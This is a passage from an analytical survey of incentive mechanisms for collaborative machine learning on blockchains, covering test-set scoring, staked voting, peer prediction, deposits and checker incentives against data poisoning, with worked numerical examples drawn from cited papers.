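Even with a perfect test set, someone has to run the models on it. Harris's code includes a warning that running them inside a smart contract is expensive and probably won't work on Ethereum. Storing the test data is expensive too. Harris and Waggoner cite an estimate that uploading all of MNIST would have cost about $65,000 at May 2019 prices. Its 10,000 test images make up a seventh of the dataset, so uploading them would have cost roughly $9,000.

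In *Proof-of-Contribution-Based Design for Collaborative Machine Learning on Blockchain*, Buyukates, He and colleagues (2023) move the scoring off the blockchain. A project owner supplies the test data and deposits the payment, and a separate computer called the aggregator scores the contributors. The aggregator also produces a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the smart contract check the calculation without repeating it or seeing the private inputs.

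To score a participant, the aggregator combines that person's update with those of a few randomly chosen others, then measures how much accuracy drops when it leaves that update out. The order of contributions matters less than in the bounty scheme, where a contributor's payment depends on who came before. But if two people supply the same useful information, removing either person's update may barely change accuracy, so both can score close to zero.

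The proofs guarantee correct arithmetic on the owner's test set, but not correct labels. Because the total reward depends on the final model's accuracy, an owner who keeps any unspent money could pay less by supplying a test set that is too hard or has wrong labels. Harris and Waggoner's locked bounty removes that incentive, but wastes the unspent money.

### Secret and public test sets

If contributors know the test set, they can train a model to do well on it without improving elsewhere. The bounty scheme avoids this by keeping 90 parts of the test set secret until all the data is in. Those parts are then revealed, so the next cycle needs a new test set. A scheme that scores contributions in every round can keep its test set private for longer, but contributors learn a little about it from each result. An attacker with many accounts could submit slightly different updates and learn which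 ones pass.

In *On-Chain Decentralized Learning and Cost-Effective Inference for DeFi Attack Mitigation*, Alhaidari, Palanisamy and Krishnamurthy (2025) use a public test set to judge contributions to a model that detects attempts to steal money from financial services on a blockchain. Anyone can stake tokens and submit a training example. A smart contract accepts the resulting model only if it improves at least one of four measures of accuracy on the test set without making any of the others worse. Accepted contributors get their stake back plus a reward that depends on the improvement, and rejected contributors lose their stake.

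A public test set almost eliminates false rejections. Contributors can run the test on their own computers first and submit only examples that pass, so they lose a stake only if someone else changes the model in the meantime. Attackers can also use the test to search privately for an example that slightly improves one measure but makes the model miss a particular kind of theft. Such an attacker will rarely lose the stake when submitting, so a larger stake has little effect.

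Alhaidari and colleagues recognise that an update could pass the test and still open a loophole. Their design lets people with staked tokens vote to restore an earlier model within a limited period, such as seven days. This means that the other participants, rather than the test set, judge such updates.

### Test sets that go out of date

A test set records what was correct when somebody labeled it. If it predates the use of "sick" as praise, contributors earn nothing for teaching the model the new meaning. They may even lose money if learning it makes the model worse on old reviews. A longer waiting time doesn't help here, though it does help with slow-learning models in deposit, refund and take.

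Alhaidari and colleagues let token holders vote to add, change or remove test examples. That keeps the test set current, but a group with enough votes could also remove the examples that would expose its attack.

Abernethy and Frongillo suggest a cheaper way to obtain fresh labels. A company could ask participants to predict the labels of a large batch of new data, say 10,000 examples, and then label only a small random sample, say 200, to check the predictions. If participants don't know which examples the company will check, they have to do well on all of them. The company could also use this method to pay participants at regular intervals, so that they don't have to wait until the end to learn how they did.

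Forecasts are easier to judge, because the correct answers become known once the events happen. *Probabilistic Prediction Markets with Intermittent Contributions* (Vitali and Pinson, 2025) analyses a market in which participants trade forecasts for rewards. Nobody can leak tomorrow's electricity demand, for example, and the answer is never out of date when it arrives. Most reviews and pictures have no such independent source of correct labels.

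### Damage that barely changes the score

An attack that harms only a small group may hardly change a test score, as with the mislabeled trucks in *Poisoned Acoustics*. A test set of 200 examples with the same 3% share of trucks would contain about six. If the attack made the model misclassify all six, with a cross-entropy loss of 5 on each, it would add at most 0.15 to the average loss. A model with a loss of 0.40 would then have a loss of no more than 0.55, far below a pass mark of 2.5.

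The bounty scheme would penalize the change only slightly. If the loss function is the share of wrong answers, the attacker pays 0.03 units, or $3 if a unit is worth $100. The penalty depends on how common trucks are in the test set, not on how much harm results from mistaking one for a car. The provider could include more trucks or give each one more weight, but would have to anticipate that somebody might target them. An attacker whose hidden trigger appears in none of the test examples would pay no penalty for it.

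## Can contributors judge one another by staked votes?

Contributors can judge one another's work without a trusted test set, as long as most voters are honest and can recognize a bad model using their own data. Staking money on votes gives voters a reason to side with the majority. That protects the model when the majority is right, but it penalizes anyone who reports a problem the others have missed.

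### One round of proposing and voting

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Against Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning with Blockchain*, designed such a scheme for federated learning. They took part of the idea from The Resistance, a board game in which players vote to expel hidden spies. Each round has four steps:

1. Selection: the system picks some participants at random as proposers and others as voters. Each of them stakes a fixed number of tokens.
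2. Training: the proposers train the shared model on their own data and submit their updates, which the blockchain averages.
3. Checking: each voter tests the averaged model on private data and votes to accept it if it scores at least 95% as well as in the previous round.
4. Decision: if more than half the voters accept the average, it becomes the new shared model. Otherwise, the system discards it.

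The tolerance of 5% allows for normal ups and downs in training. A voter who measured 0.90 in the last round accepts any score of at least 0.855. Dong and colleagues found that a much smaller tolerance slowed learning, while a much larger one left most attackers in the system.

Proposers' and voters' stakes are settled separately. If the voters accept the average, the proposers keep their stakes and share a pool of stakes that earlier proposers forfeited. If the voters reject it, every proposer in that round loses their stake. Voters in the minority lose their stakes to the majority. Suppose 45 voters stake 8 tokens each, and 30 of them vote to accept. The other 15 lose 120 tokens between them, and each member of the majority gains 4. Anyone who can no longer afford a stake must leave permanently.

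### Accuracy on loans and chest X-rays

Dong and colleagues tested the scheme with 50 simulated participants, each starting with 64 tokens. Every round had five proposers and 45 voters. The attackers trained on wrong labels but kept their updates close to the previous model, which makes poisoned updates harder to spot.

In one experiment, the model predicted whether borrowers would repay their loans. In the other, it looked for ten diseases in 60,000 chest X-rays, and the mix of diseases differed between participants. The X-ray score is the chance that the model ranks a random image with a disease above a random image without it, so guessing scores 0.5.

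| Attackers | Loans, no defence | Loans, staked votes | X-rays, no defence | X-rays, staked votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.975 | | 0.695 | |
| 10% | 0.963 | 0.965 | 0.677 | 0.683 |
| 20% | 0.946 | 0.969 | 0.640 | 0.688 |
| 30% | 0.801 | 0.952 | 0.594 | 0.676 |
| 40% | 0.709 | 0.955 | 0.483 | 0.673 |

The scheme makes almost no difference with 10% attackers. With 40%, it recovers most of the accuracy lost on loans and keeps the X-ray model useful, while the undefended model does no better than guessing. These results are averages of five runs. At 40%, the loan results also varied much more between runs without the scheme, with a standard deviation of 0.266 compared with 0.021.

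The attackers in these comparisons submit harmful updates but always vote honestly, so the table shows how well honest voting works. They also can't decide to stop attacking, so the improvement must come from filtering or exclusion rather than deterrence.

Dong and colleagues didn't test the votes without the stakes, so it is unclear how much exclusion added to the effect of voting. Varying the stake from 2 to 32 tokens hardly affected the final accuracy on the loan data. That could be because the votes provided most of the protection, but the attackers' balances fell at every stake tested, though more slowly at smaller ones, so exclusion may also have contributed.

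### Honest proposers who share a round with attackers

A larger stake removes attackers sooner, but it can also bankrupt honest proposers because the voters judge only the average. When Dong and colleagues raised the stake, attackers survived for fewer rounds, and so did honest proposers if there were many attackers.

As a rough calculation, suppose voters reject the average whenever at least three of the five proposers are attackers. With 20 attackers among 50 participants, an attacker who proposes loses the stake about 51% of the time, and an honest proposer loses it about 18% of the time. If the stake is 32 tokens, two losses use up a participant's initial 64. An attacker has about a 26% chance of losing both of the first two proposals, compared with about 3% for an honest participant.

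At a stake of 8, a participant has to lose eight times to use up the same tokens. This makes an honest participant much less likely to go bankrupt through bad luck, but it also lets attackers last longer. Each participant proposes about once every ten rounds, so even an attacker who lost every time would last about 80 rounds, compared with 20 at the higher stake.

Attackers can also profit when they are in the minority. If two of the five proposers in an accepted round are attackers, they take two fifths of the pool. With 10% attackers and a stake of 8, the voters didn't reject anything until around round 32, so the attackers lost nothing before then.

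### A separate vote on each update

Voting on each update separately would spare honest proposers. *Robust Blockchained Federated Learning with Model Validation and Proof-of-Stake Inspired Consensus* (Chen, Asif and colleagues, 2021) describes a system called VBFL that does this. In the experiments, 12 of 20 devices train on handwritten digits in each round, five validate the updates and three record the results on a blockchain. Three of the 20 devices are malicious and add random noise to their updates.

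A single update is harder to judge than an average of several. The validators first compared each update with the previous shared model, but honest training on one device's data also lowered accuracy sharply, so they couldn't tell honest updates from noisy ones. In the version that worked, each validator trained briefly on its own data and voted against any update that scored more than 8 percentage points below the resulting model. The shared model reached 87% accuracy, compared with about 12% without validation.

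The researchers chose the limit of 8 points using logs that identified the malicious devices, and real validators wouldn't have that information. Accuracy was also about ten points lower than without attackers. The researchers attribute this to the model never properly learning the malicious devices' data. But they had divided the images at random, so losing 15% of them would normally lower accuracy by much less than ten points. Mistaken votes may explain part of the gap.

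Accuracy barely changed when the malicious devices reversed their votes, but this was an easy test. They need three of the five votes to win, and there are only three malicious devices, so if all of them are validators, none is left to submit a noisy update.

VBFL doesn't test deposits either. A device's "stake" is the sum of its past rewards, and it determines which device's record of the round counts. A device earns no reward for an update that fails the vote, but it never forfeits the stake it has already earned. After six failures in a row, the other devices exclude it.

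### When a dishonest vote pays

Dong and colleagues present a theorem that rational attackers have no reason to vote dishonestly. Suppose a share r of the voters are attackers who all vote the wrong way, and everyone stakes s. If r is less than one half, each attacker loses s. If r is more than one half, the attackers divide the honest voters' stakes, and each gains s × (1 − r)/r. The proof averages these results over every r from 0 to 1, treating all values as equally likely:

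average = −0.5s + (ln 2 − 0.5)s ≈ −0.31s

An attacker therefore loses about 31% of a stake per vote on average.

This average conflicts with the paper's assumption that attackers are always a minority. In the experiments, attackers could never win a vote because they held at most 20 of the 45 seats on a panel. In a test with only honest proposers, dishonest voters ran out of tokens within about 40 rounds. This is close to what the smallest stake implies, since 64 tokens cover 32 lost votes and a participant who votes in nine rounds out of ten would lose that many in about 36 rounds.

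Small panels are less safe. If the system draws five voters independently from a population with 40% attackers, the attackers have a majority about 32% of the time. The figure falls to 21% with 15 voters and 15% with 25, but every additional voter has to download and test the model.

On the five-person panel, an attacker who always votes dishonestly loses about 0.21 of a stake per vote on average, so the theorem's conclusion still seems to hold for that strategy. But attackers who work together can count how many of them are on the panel and vote dishonestly only when they have a majority. They then never lose a stake, and each gains about 0.27 of a stake per vote on average, at the expense of the honest voters.

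The theorem also leaves out the attackers' outside gain. Even if they vote dishonestly every time, they profit when each vote they win is worth more than about 1.3 stakes to the group.

Honest voters also make mistakes. Suppose 20 attackers and 25 honest participants vote on an honest update. The attackers can block it if three honest voters reject it by mistake. If each honest voter independently makes this mistake 5% of the time, the attackers block the update in about 13% of such votes, and each time all five honest proposers lose their stakes.

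In an open network, one person could also create the majority with Sybil accounts. Outvoting 30 honest participants would take 31 accounts with 64 tokens each. The attacker would stake 1,984 tokens in total and could keep them, since the majority doesn't forfeit its voting stakes. *ZK-HybridFL* (2026) instead weights each vote by the number of tokens behind it, so dividing money among several accounts gains nothing. It also takes part of the stake from anyone who wrongly disputes a valid record. But this system requires honest participants to hold most of the staked money, not just to outnumber the dishonest ones.

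### Agreement on a shared mistake

A vote can fail even without attackers if people can guess how others will answer. In *Crowd & Prejudice*, Della Penna and Reid (2012) study paid labellers who want to seem well informed so that employers keep hiring them. The employers have no correct answers to check against, so they trust labellers who agree with one another.

Labellers may share what Della Penna and Reid call a prejudice, a belief about the answer that has nothing to do with the truth. One of their examples is translation, where people may assume that a foreign word means what it sounds like. The German word "Gift", for instance, means "poison". A labeller who knows this but expects everyone else to answer "present" will look unreliable if they give the correct answer.

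Della Penna and Reid show that no rule based only on agreement can always avoid this. One group of labellers might all know the truth and report it, while a second group, working on different items, reports only a shared prejudice in answers that follow exactly the same pattern. A project that sees only the answers can't tell the groups apart, so it must trust both or distrust both, and either way it misjudges one of them.

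Staked votes penalize voters who disagree with the majority. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, most rounds ended in acceptance, so a voter could skip testing the model and accept everything. If all voters did this, every poisoned update would pass and no voter would lose a stake. A single voter who instead tested the model and voted against it would lose their stake.

### A few trusted labels

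If the project knows the correct translation of "Gift" and a few similar words, it can identify labellers who translate by sound. It can then use the reliable labellers' answers to judge others who worked on the same items, and so on through the whole group. Della Penna and Reid conclude that informed labellers then do best by telling the truth, whatever the others do, provided they can't tell which items the project will check.

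Deposits can reduce the number of trusted labels the project needs. Suppose looking up a word costs a labeller 0.30 in effort and raises the chance of matching the trusted answer from 60% to 90%. If the project checks a share q of the labels and keeps a deposit d for each mismatch, making the effort pays when:

0.3 × q × d > 0.30

The project has to check more than 10% of the labels if the deposit is 10, but only a little over 1% if it is 100. Honest labellers lose an average of about 0.10 per label through mistakes in either case, but their losses are rarer and bigger with the larger deposit.

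Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, asked whether it helps to reward labellers for agreeing with one another in addition to checking some of their work. Their example was students who grade one another's essays, who can agree on a grade without reading an essay by basing it on length. Gao and colleagues found that occasional checks by a teaching assistant, with a flat payment otherwise, required fewer trusted grades than a mixture of checks and rewards for agreement.

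*Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) objects that this result assumes from the start that rewards for agreement don't help. But it accepts that such easily obtained signals exist in many real settings, and that their existence may still be a strong argument against those rewards.

### Rewards for unlikely agreement

Peer prediction is meant to work without trusted labels by paying less for agreement that would probably have happened anyway. *Reward-Based 1-bit Compressed Federated Distillation on Blockchain* (Witt, Zafar and colleagues, 2021) combines it with deposits. Participants train models on their own data and use those models to label the same public set of images. A smart contract takes the most common label for each image, and everyone trains on those labels. To prevent copying, participants submit a hash of their labels before anyone reveals theirs.

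The contract compares each label with those of the other participants. If R is the share of all their labels that are the same as this one, the payment is:

- 1/R − β for a match
- −β for a mismatch

Here β is a penalty that participants agree on in advance. Suppose the images show ten digits equally often, so R is 0.1 and a match pays 10 − β. Someone who guesses is right one time in ten and earns 1 − β on average. If everyone answers "0" to everything, R rises to 1, and each match also pays 1 − β. If β is 1, both strategies earn nothing, while someone whose labels match 90% of the time earns 8 per image.

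The deposits pay for these rewards, so below-average participants get back less than they put in. A participant forfeits the deposit for miscounting labels or for failing to reveal them after committing to them, both of which a computer can prove.

The formula still rewards participants who consistently agree on wrong labels. Suppose ten participants have perfect models, but four of them shift every label to the next digit, as the attackers in Commey and colleagues' experiment did. Each digit stays equally common. An attacker matches three of the nine others and earns 3.33 − β, while an honest participant matches five and earns 5.56 − β. If β is 1, the attackers still make a profit. If β is 4, they lose money while the honest participants still profit. But with six attackers, the two groups' earnings are swapped, so only the attackers profit when β is 4.

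Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, prove that this problem is general. A scheme that doesn't know beforehand how labels are distributed can't guarantee that reporting the truth pays more than a swap of labels that everyone agrees on. They consider such swaps unnatural because of the extreme coordination required. That coordination is hard for independent strangers but easy for one person with many accounts.

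Witt and colleagues tested a different kind of collusion with ten participants. The colluders labelled the digits 0 to 4 as "0" and the rest as "9". This made "0" and "9" more common, so the formula paid less for them, and the colluders earned less than honest participants even when there were many colluders. Shifting the labels would be a harder test because it leaves the frequencies unchanged.

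Rare labels can also make it more profitable to report the answer that is probably wrong. Suppose 90% of all labels are "a" and 10% are "b", and a participant thinks there is an 80% chance that others will label an image "a". Ignoring the penalty, the participant expects to earn 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89, by reporting "a" and 0.2/0.1, or 2, by reporting "b". Witt and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which disappears when all labels are equally common.

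Liu and Wei (2020), in *Incentives for Federated Learning*, use a related payment to reward whole models. They prove that telling the truth remains the best strategy when fewer than half the participants are attackers, provided the honest models are as accurate as possible. The limit is lower if the honest models are less accurate. For example, if they misclassify 20% of each of two classes and the best possible model misclassifies 5%, the proof applies only when attackers make up less than 40% of participants.

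Participants also have to judge several of the same items. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) shows that for a large family of such payments, if the number of shared items is fixed, it must be at least four. This is a problem for schemes in which each contributor submits a single, different example.

### Payments for whole datasets

Another version of peer prediction compares entire datasets. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) proposes paying people for the mutual information between their report and another person's. Mutual information measures how much one report helps predict the other, and distorting a report can't increase it.

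Chen, Shen and Zheng (2020), in *Truthful Data Acquisition via Peer Prediction*, applied this to a buyer who has no test data and wants to estimate an unknown quantity θ. The buyer compares what a provider's data implies about θ with what everyone else's data implies:

score = ln Σ [P(θ given the provider's data) × P(θ given the others' data) / P(θ)]

The sum covers all possible values of θ. Suppose θ is whether a machine is faulty, the odds are even beforehand, and the other providers' data makes a fault 80% likely. The buyer converts the scores into payments from 0 to 100, where 0 is the lowest possible score and 100 the highest. If no dataset can make a fault less than 10% or more than 90% likely, the payments are:

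| Probability of a fault according to the provider's data | Score | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.39 | 93 |
| 50% (the data is uninformative) | 0 | 67 |
| 10% | −0.65 | 24 |

The guarantee of truthfulness depends on strong assumptions. Providers' datasets must be related only through θ, so a shared bias breaks the guarantee. The buyer also needs an accepted statistical model to calculate the probabilities. Such a model is realistic for a simple regression but much harder to obtain for a large neural network. *Proper Dataset Valuation by Pointwise Mutual Information* (2024) describes even the basic calculation as a complex integral.

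Even then, providers are guaranteed only to earn at least as much by being honest as by lying, and only if the other providers are honest. When the buyer estimates the average of normally distributed data with a known spread, the score depends on how much data a provider submits but may not change if the values are false.

Finally, the buyer has to verify identities so that each provider submits only one dataset. Chen, Shen and Zheng warn that someone with no data can earn money by fabricating it, and can earn more by opening several accounts. In the example, each account that submits uninformative data earns 67 because payments are never negative.

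A deposit could remove this profit. If every provider paid in 67 first, the one with uninformative data would break even, the one whose data agreed with the others would gain 26, and the one whose data contradicted them would lose 43. But an honest provider with unusual data would also lose 43. Chen, Shen and Zheng ruled out negative payments so that honest providers would take part.

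## Who checks the data, and can an attacker win back a lost deposit?

A deposit deters attackers only if someone finds the bad data. If checkers are paid only from forfeited deposits, they earn nothing when everyone behaves, so they stop checking and attackers can again poison data without losing their deposits. An attacker can also recover part of a lost deposit by secretly running some of the accounts that receive a share of it. Destroying part of each forfeited deposit limits this recovery but leaves less money for honest checkers.

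### Why checkers stop checking

A verifier checks someone else's work and reports "Success" or "Fail". If the work is always honest, the correct report is always "Success", so the verifier can send it without checking. *It Takes Two* (2024) uses this argument to prove that no payment rule can make honest work and honest checking an equilibrium together. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) states the result, known as the verifier's dilemma, for verifiers who report only "Success" or "Fail".

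The result is instead an inspection game, in which one player decides whether to break a rule and the other decides whether to pay for an inspection. According to *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013), both players choose at random in the only equilibrium, so inspections and violations both continue.

The amount of poisoning depends on what checking costs and pays. If a check costs c, finding a bad contribution pays w, and a share b of contributions is bad, each check earns b × w − c on average. Checkers break even when:

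b = c / w

If checking costs 0.2 and the reward for finding bad data is 25, checkers break even when 0.8% of the data is bad. More people check when the share is higher than that, because checking is profitable. When it is lower, checkers lose money and cut back, which makes poisoning safer.

The attacker's gain, which doesn't appear in this formula, determines how often checkers look at contributions but not how much data is bad. An attacker who gains 10 from an unchecked contribution and loses a deposit of 50 on a checked one breaks even when checkers look at one contribution in six. If the gain rises to 40, checkers look at 44% of contributions, but the share of bad data is still 0.8%.

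A model may easily tolerate 0.8% of random wrong labels, but in the vehicle-recognition experiment described earlier, changing 0.5% of the labels made the model mistake almost every truck for a car. The 0.8% figure also assumes that a check always finds the fault. If checkers recognise only one bad contribution in five, they break even when 4% of contributions are bad.

Checkers who use the model themselves have another reason to check, because they lose if a cheat goes uncaught. *opML* (2024) analyses a system in which validators can check the results of AI models that other people run. In equilibrium, the person running the model cheats with probability C/(R + L), where C is the cost of checking, R is the reward for catching a cheat and L is the validator's own loss if nobody catches it. With a loss of 15 in the example above, the bad share would fall from 0.8% to 0.5%.

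Under the deposit, refund and take scheme, finding data that the model rejects takes almost no effort. Finding wrong labels that the model accepts takes much more, because someone has to read the data. An account with 60% of the refunded contributions can take $30 of a $50 deposit, but it first has to submit a correction, which costs 72 cents in fees. If reading one review takes 20 cents' worth of time, reading is worthwhile only when at least 0.7% of reviews have wrong labels that the model accepts.

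### Paying for checks that find nothing

A sponsor could pay checkers a fixed fee for every contribution they check. If the fee is 0.25 and a check costs 0.2, people will sign up even when all the data is good. But a checker who approves everything without looking earns 0.25, while one who looks earns 0.05.

The sponsor gives checkers a reason to look by planting contributions that it knows to be bad and paying checkers for each one they find. If checking a contribution costs 0.2 and the reward is 25, planting one in every 125 contributions lets checkers break even without any real poison to find. The sponsor then pays an average of 0.2 per contribution, which covers the full cost of checking each one once.

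If checkers also put up deposits, the sponsor can plant fewer bad items. Suppose the sponsor pays 0.25 per check, plants one bad item in every 200, and takes 50 from a checker's deposit each time they approve a planted item. A checker who approves everything loses an average of 0.25 per item, which cancels out the pay. A careful checker who misses 5% of the planted items loses only about 0.01 per item and, after the cost of doing the check, makes a profit of about 0.04.

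This meets the standard that *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* sets. When cheating is rare enough, a verifier should expect to profit if she checks honestly, and not otherwise. A fixed fee alone would let lazy verifiers profit too, while honest verifiers would lose money if they were rewarded only for catching real cheating.

Planted items must resemble real attacks, or checkers will learn to find only the planted ones. The sponsor also has to keep planted items out of the model, which is difficult in the "deposit, refund and take" scheme because the model trains on data before evaluating it. *It Takes Two* instead proposes peer prediction, which needs no planted items but may be vulnerable to checkers who coordinate their reports.

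### Recovering a deposit through other accounts

Suppose a contract pays a fraction α of a forfeited deposit D to checkers, and the attacker's other accounts receive a share φ of that payout. The attacker gets φαD back, which leaves:

loss = (1 − φα)D

The deposit, refund and take scheme pays out the whole deposit, so α is 1. Each reporter's share depends on its record, so φ is the attacker's share of the refunded contributions. In the earlier worked example, the attacker's second account had 10 of the 100 refunds, so he lost $45 of his $50 deposit.

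The attacker can buy a larger share of each forfeited deposit by earning more refunds on the second account. With 80 more, it would have as many refunds as all the honest accounts together and would receive $25 of each deposit instead of $5. If he submits only reviews that the model already classifies correctly, he risks little, and the fees come to at most about $58. The extra $20 per deposit would cover those fees after three forfeited deposits.

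The attacker can also claim any money that others leave unclaimed after the last deadline, as the bad agent could in Harris's simulations, so he loses only what other people claim. If account A takes its $30 but account B forgets its $15, the attacker can collect that $15 as well as his own $5 and lose only $30. The scheme is weakest in projects that people have stopped watching, because if nobody claims anything, including the model's creator, the attacker gets the whole deposit back and loses only the fees and the use of his money while he waits.

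Only the money an attacker loses can deter him, so a designer must divide the minimum deposit calculated earlier by 1 − φα. In that example, a judge that caught 20% of the poison and wrongly rejected 2% of honest data needed a deposit between 200 and 260. If attackers recover 40% of what they forfeit, the minimum rises to 333, which is above the 260 limit, so no deposit works.

The designer usually can't tell who owns which account, so φ is unknown. Burning part of the deposit, by destroying it or locking it away forever, guarantees a minimum loss. If the contract burns half, the attacker loses at least half even if his own accounts collect the rest. Harris and Waggoner lock up the unspent part of the bounty in their other scheme for a similar reason. But burning reduces the reward for honest checkers. With a deposit of 50 and a checking cost of 0.2, checking breaks even when 0.4% of the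 data is bad if the finder receives the whole deposit, and when 0.8% is bad if the contract burns half.

### How much of the deposit to pay out

Lee, Nguyen and Lee (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols*, calculate when a payout can be large enough to reward honest checkers but small enough that attackers still lose money. They study blockchains that accept the results of outside computations unless someone challenges them in time. A proposer puts up a deposit with each result. If a challenger proves the result false, the contract pays a fraction α of the deposit to the winning challengers and burns the rest. This applies to training data only by analogy, because a challenger usually can't prove that a label is wrong the way they can with a computation.

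Lee and colleagues require that honest challengers have no expected loss of money when they act against a false result, and that the proposer and any colluding challengers together lose at least a share η of the deposit.

Rewarding only one winning challenger causes problems however the system decides who comes first:

- If the proposer sells first place, a colluding challenger can outbid everyone, because the payment goes back to the proposer. Honest challengers never win, and they lose what they spent on finding the fraud.
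- If an outside party sells first place, competing bidders push up the price until winning is worth almost nothing. The winner can't recover the cost of finding the fraud.
- If the order is random, each of N challengers wins with probability 1/N. The payout must cover what all of them spent on finding the fraud, plus the winner's cost of proving it, so it has to grow with N.

If everyone with a valid challenge gets an equal share, nobody needs to pay to be first. When each challenger spends c, the payout αD must be at least Nc. The required loss sets the upper limit, so α must lie in this range:

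Nc / D ≤ α ≤ the smaller of 1 and (1 − η) / φ

Suppose there are 20 challengers, eight of whom work for the attacker, so φ is 0.4. Each challenger spends 1, the deposit is 50, and the attacker must lose at least 80% of it. The fraction α then has to be between 0.4 and 0.5. At 0.45, the contract pays out 22.50 and each challenger receives about 1.13. The colluders recover 9, so the attacker loses 41, or 82% of the deposit. The range changes with the required loss and the number of challengers:

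| Challengers (eight colluding) | Required loss | Smallest α | Largest α | Workable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80% | 0.4 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 20 | 90% | 0.4 | 0.25 | No |
| 40 | 80% | 0.8 | 1 | Yes |
| 60 | 80% | 1.2 | 1 | No |

Lee and colleagues emphasise that the necessary deposit can depend on the number of colluders rather than the total number of challengers, but they acknowledge that this holds only while colluders make up a large enough share of the challengers. With eight colluders and a required loss of 80%, a deposit of 40 is enough for up to 40 challengers. Beyond that, each additional challenger adds 1 to the minimum deposit.

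By Lee and colleagues' formulas, sharing the reward costs more than paying a single winner when the order is random, because every challenger has to prove the fraud. The advantage of sharing is that attackers can't buy the whole reward.

The first requirement also covers only cases of fraud, so it leaves out the cost of checking honest results. If 1% of contributions are bad and each check costs 0.2, a checker spends 20 per bad contribution found. For 20 checkers to break even, the payout would have to be 400, which is more than the largest deposit honest contributors would accept in the earlier example. A single checker would need only 20, so most of the others would probably give up.

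### Paying for votes in advance

iDML, the system by Yu and colleagues, pays its checkers even when they find nothing wrong. A device called the learner asks a neighbouring device to train its model. The learner pays in advance, and the neighbour and several validators put up stakes. The validators then test the updated model and vote to accept it unless its accuracy has fallen by more than a set tolerance.

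If the learner pays 10 and 30% of it is for validators, three validators can produce these results:

| Votes | Neighbour | Each "yes" voter | Each "no" voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three yes | +7 | +1 | |
| Two yes, one no | +7 | +2 | −1 |
| One yes, two no | −10 | −3.33 | +6.67 |
| Three no | −10 | | +3.33 |
| No votes | +10 | | |

When most neighbours are honest, a validator can vote "yes" without testing anything and still earn 1. Validators can earn more by jointly rejecting good work, because they then share the neighbour's stake. The learner also gets its payment back, even though it has already received the update.

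If nobody votes, iDML accepts the update and the neighbour keeps the whole payment. This could happen often on an expensive blockchain, because validators who expected to earn less than the voting fee would have no financial reason to vote. In January 2023, a vote cost about $1.73 on Ethereum and less than half a cent on Polygon.

Yu and colleagues argue that submitting fake work can't be profitable on average because the penalty is at least as large as the possible gain, but the average also depends on how often the validators catch fake work. In this example, a cheating neighbour gains 7 if the fake update is accepted and loses 10 if it is rejected, so cheating loses money on average only if the validators reject more than 41% of fake updates.

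Yu and colleagues support iDML's design with a simulation but don't prove an equilibrium. Ten of 50 devices flipped labels, and at first accuracy was about as poor as without iDML. It recovered once the attackers' stakes had fallen below the minimum for taking part, so the improvement came from excluding them. The honest validators always ran their tests, so the simulation can't show whether paid validators would do so. Yu and colleagues also concede that iDML can't stop a group that supplies both the neighbours and the validators.

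### Paying for results that are hard to fake

*DICE* (Lin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) makes it harder for validators to collect a reward without doing their work, which is to test and combine updates to a large model. A client sets aside a fixed reward for them in each round. Validators have to report detailed results, such as the model's outputs on test data. Each validator first submits a hash of its results and its own address, then reveals the full results later. A validator that skipped the test would have to guess the outputs, and copying another validator's hash wouldn't help because that hash was computed from the other validator's address. The verifier's dilemma theorem doesn't apply to this scheme because it covers only reports of "Success" or "Fail".

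When validators disagree about a task, a randomly chosen committee repeats it and votes. DICE then burns part of the stake of anyone who submitted a wrong result:

penalty = base amount + share of tasks affected by disputes × validators' total reward

In the experiments, the base amount was 10 and the total reward was 100. If disputes affect 30% of tasks, each wrong result costs 40, while the most that validators could gain by provoking the disputes is 30. DICE burns the whole penalty, so an attacker can't recover any of it through a second account. It can do this because the client pays the checkers.

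Lin and colleagues prove that a designer can make the chance of adopting a false result for any given task as small as desired, assuming that honest validators hold more than two thirds of the staked money and the client has no reason to cheat. The system also needs many validators. An experiment with 100 contributors used 1,173 validators, even though it allowed a failure probability of 1% instead of the one in a trillion used in the analysis. The protection against copying covers only results taken from honest validators, so one person with ten staked accounts could run each test once and collect ten rewards.

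The main experiments ran with burning switched off, so their accuracy results don't measure the penalty's effect. A separate test made 20% of validators provoke disputes whenever this was profitable. Each honest validator had to carry out about 90% of all tasks without penalties, but only 6% to 11% with them. This measures how much work deterrence would save, but it doesn't show that the penalty would deter real attackers, because Lin and colleagues programmed the simulated ones to respond to it.

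### Replacing checkers with proofs

A system can sometimes do without checkers. *SettleFL* (Liang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the aggregator, which combines model updates and decides what each contributor earns. In one version of the system, the aggregator publishes a hash of the payments in each round, and anyone who finds an inconsistency can challenge it. If the aggregator then proves that the payments are valid, it receives the challenger's deposit; otherwise, it pays a penalty.

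In the other version, the aggregator supplies a proof in every round, so nobody has to look for errors. With 800 participants and 50 rounds on an Ethereum test network, fees at February 2026 prices would have been $4.00 for the first version and $5.54 for the second. Doing without checkers would have added only $1.54 in fees, plus the computing time to produce the proofs.

For the version with challenges, Liang and colleagues argue that honest checking is an equilibrium if the penalty paid to a successful challenger is greater than the transaction fee. In their example, an honest participant earns 2 for training and 3 for catching the aggregator, and pays a fee of 1, which leaves 4, compared with 2 for a participant who doesn't check. But the calculation assumes that the aggregator is honest, so there is nothing to catch. Without the 3, checking earns no more than not checking, and less if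 it takes any effort. The condition does mean that someone who has already found fraud should report it.

Participants still have some reason to check, because their pay is at stake. Liang and colleagues expect participants to lose at most one round's reward before they notice and leave. But the analysis excludes collusion between the aggregator and participants. If the first challenger receives the whole penalty, an attacker's accomplice could make the challenge and give the money back.

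The version with a proof in every round avoids both problems, but it guarantees only that the aggregator records and pays the rewards consistently. Liang and colleagues leave it to other methods to value contributions, so an aggregator that gives poisoned data a high score can still produce a valid proof.

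## Which poisoned contributions can pass the checks and keep their deposits?

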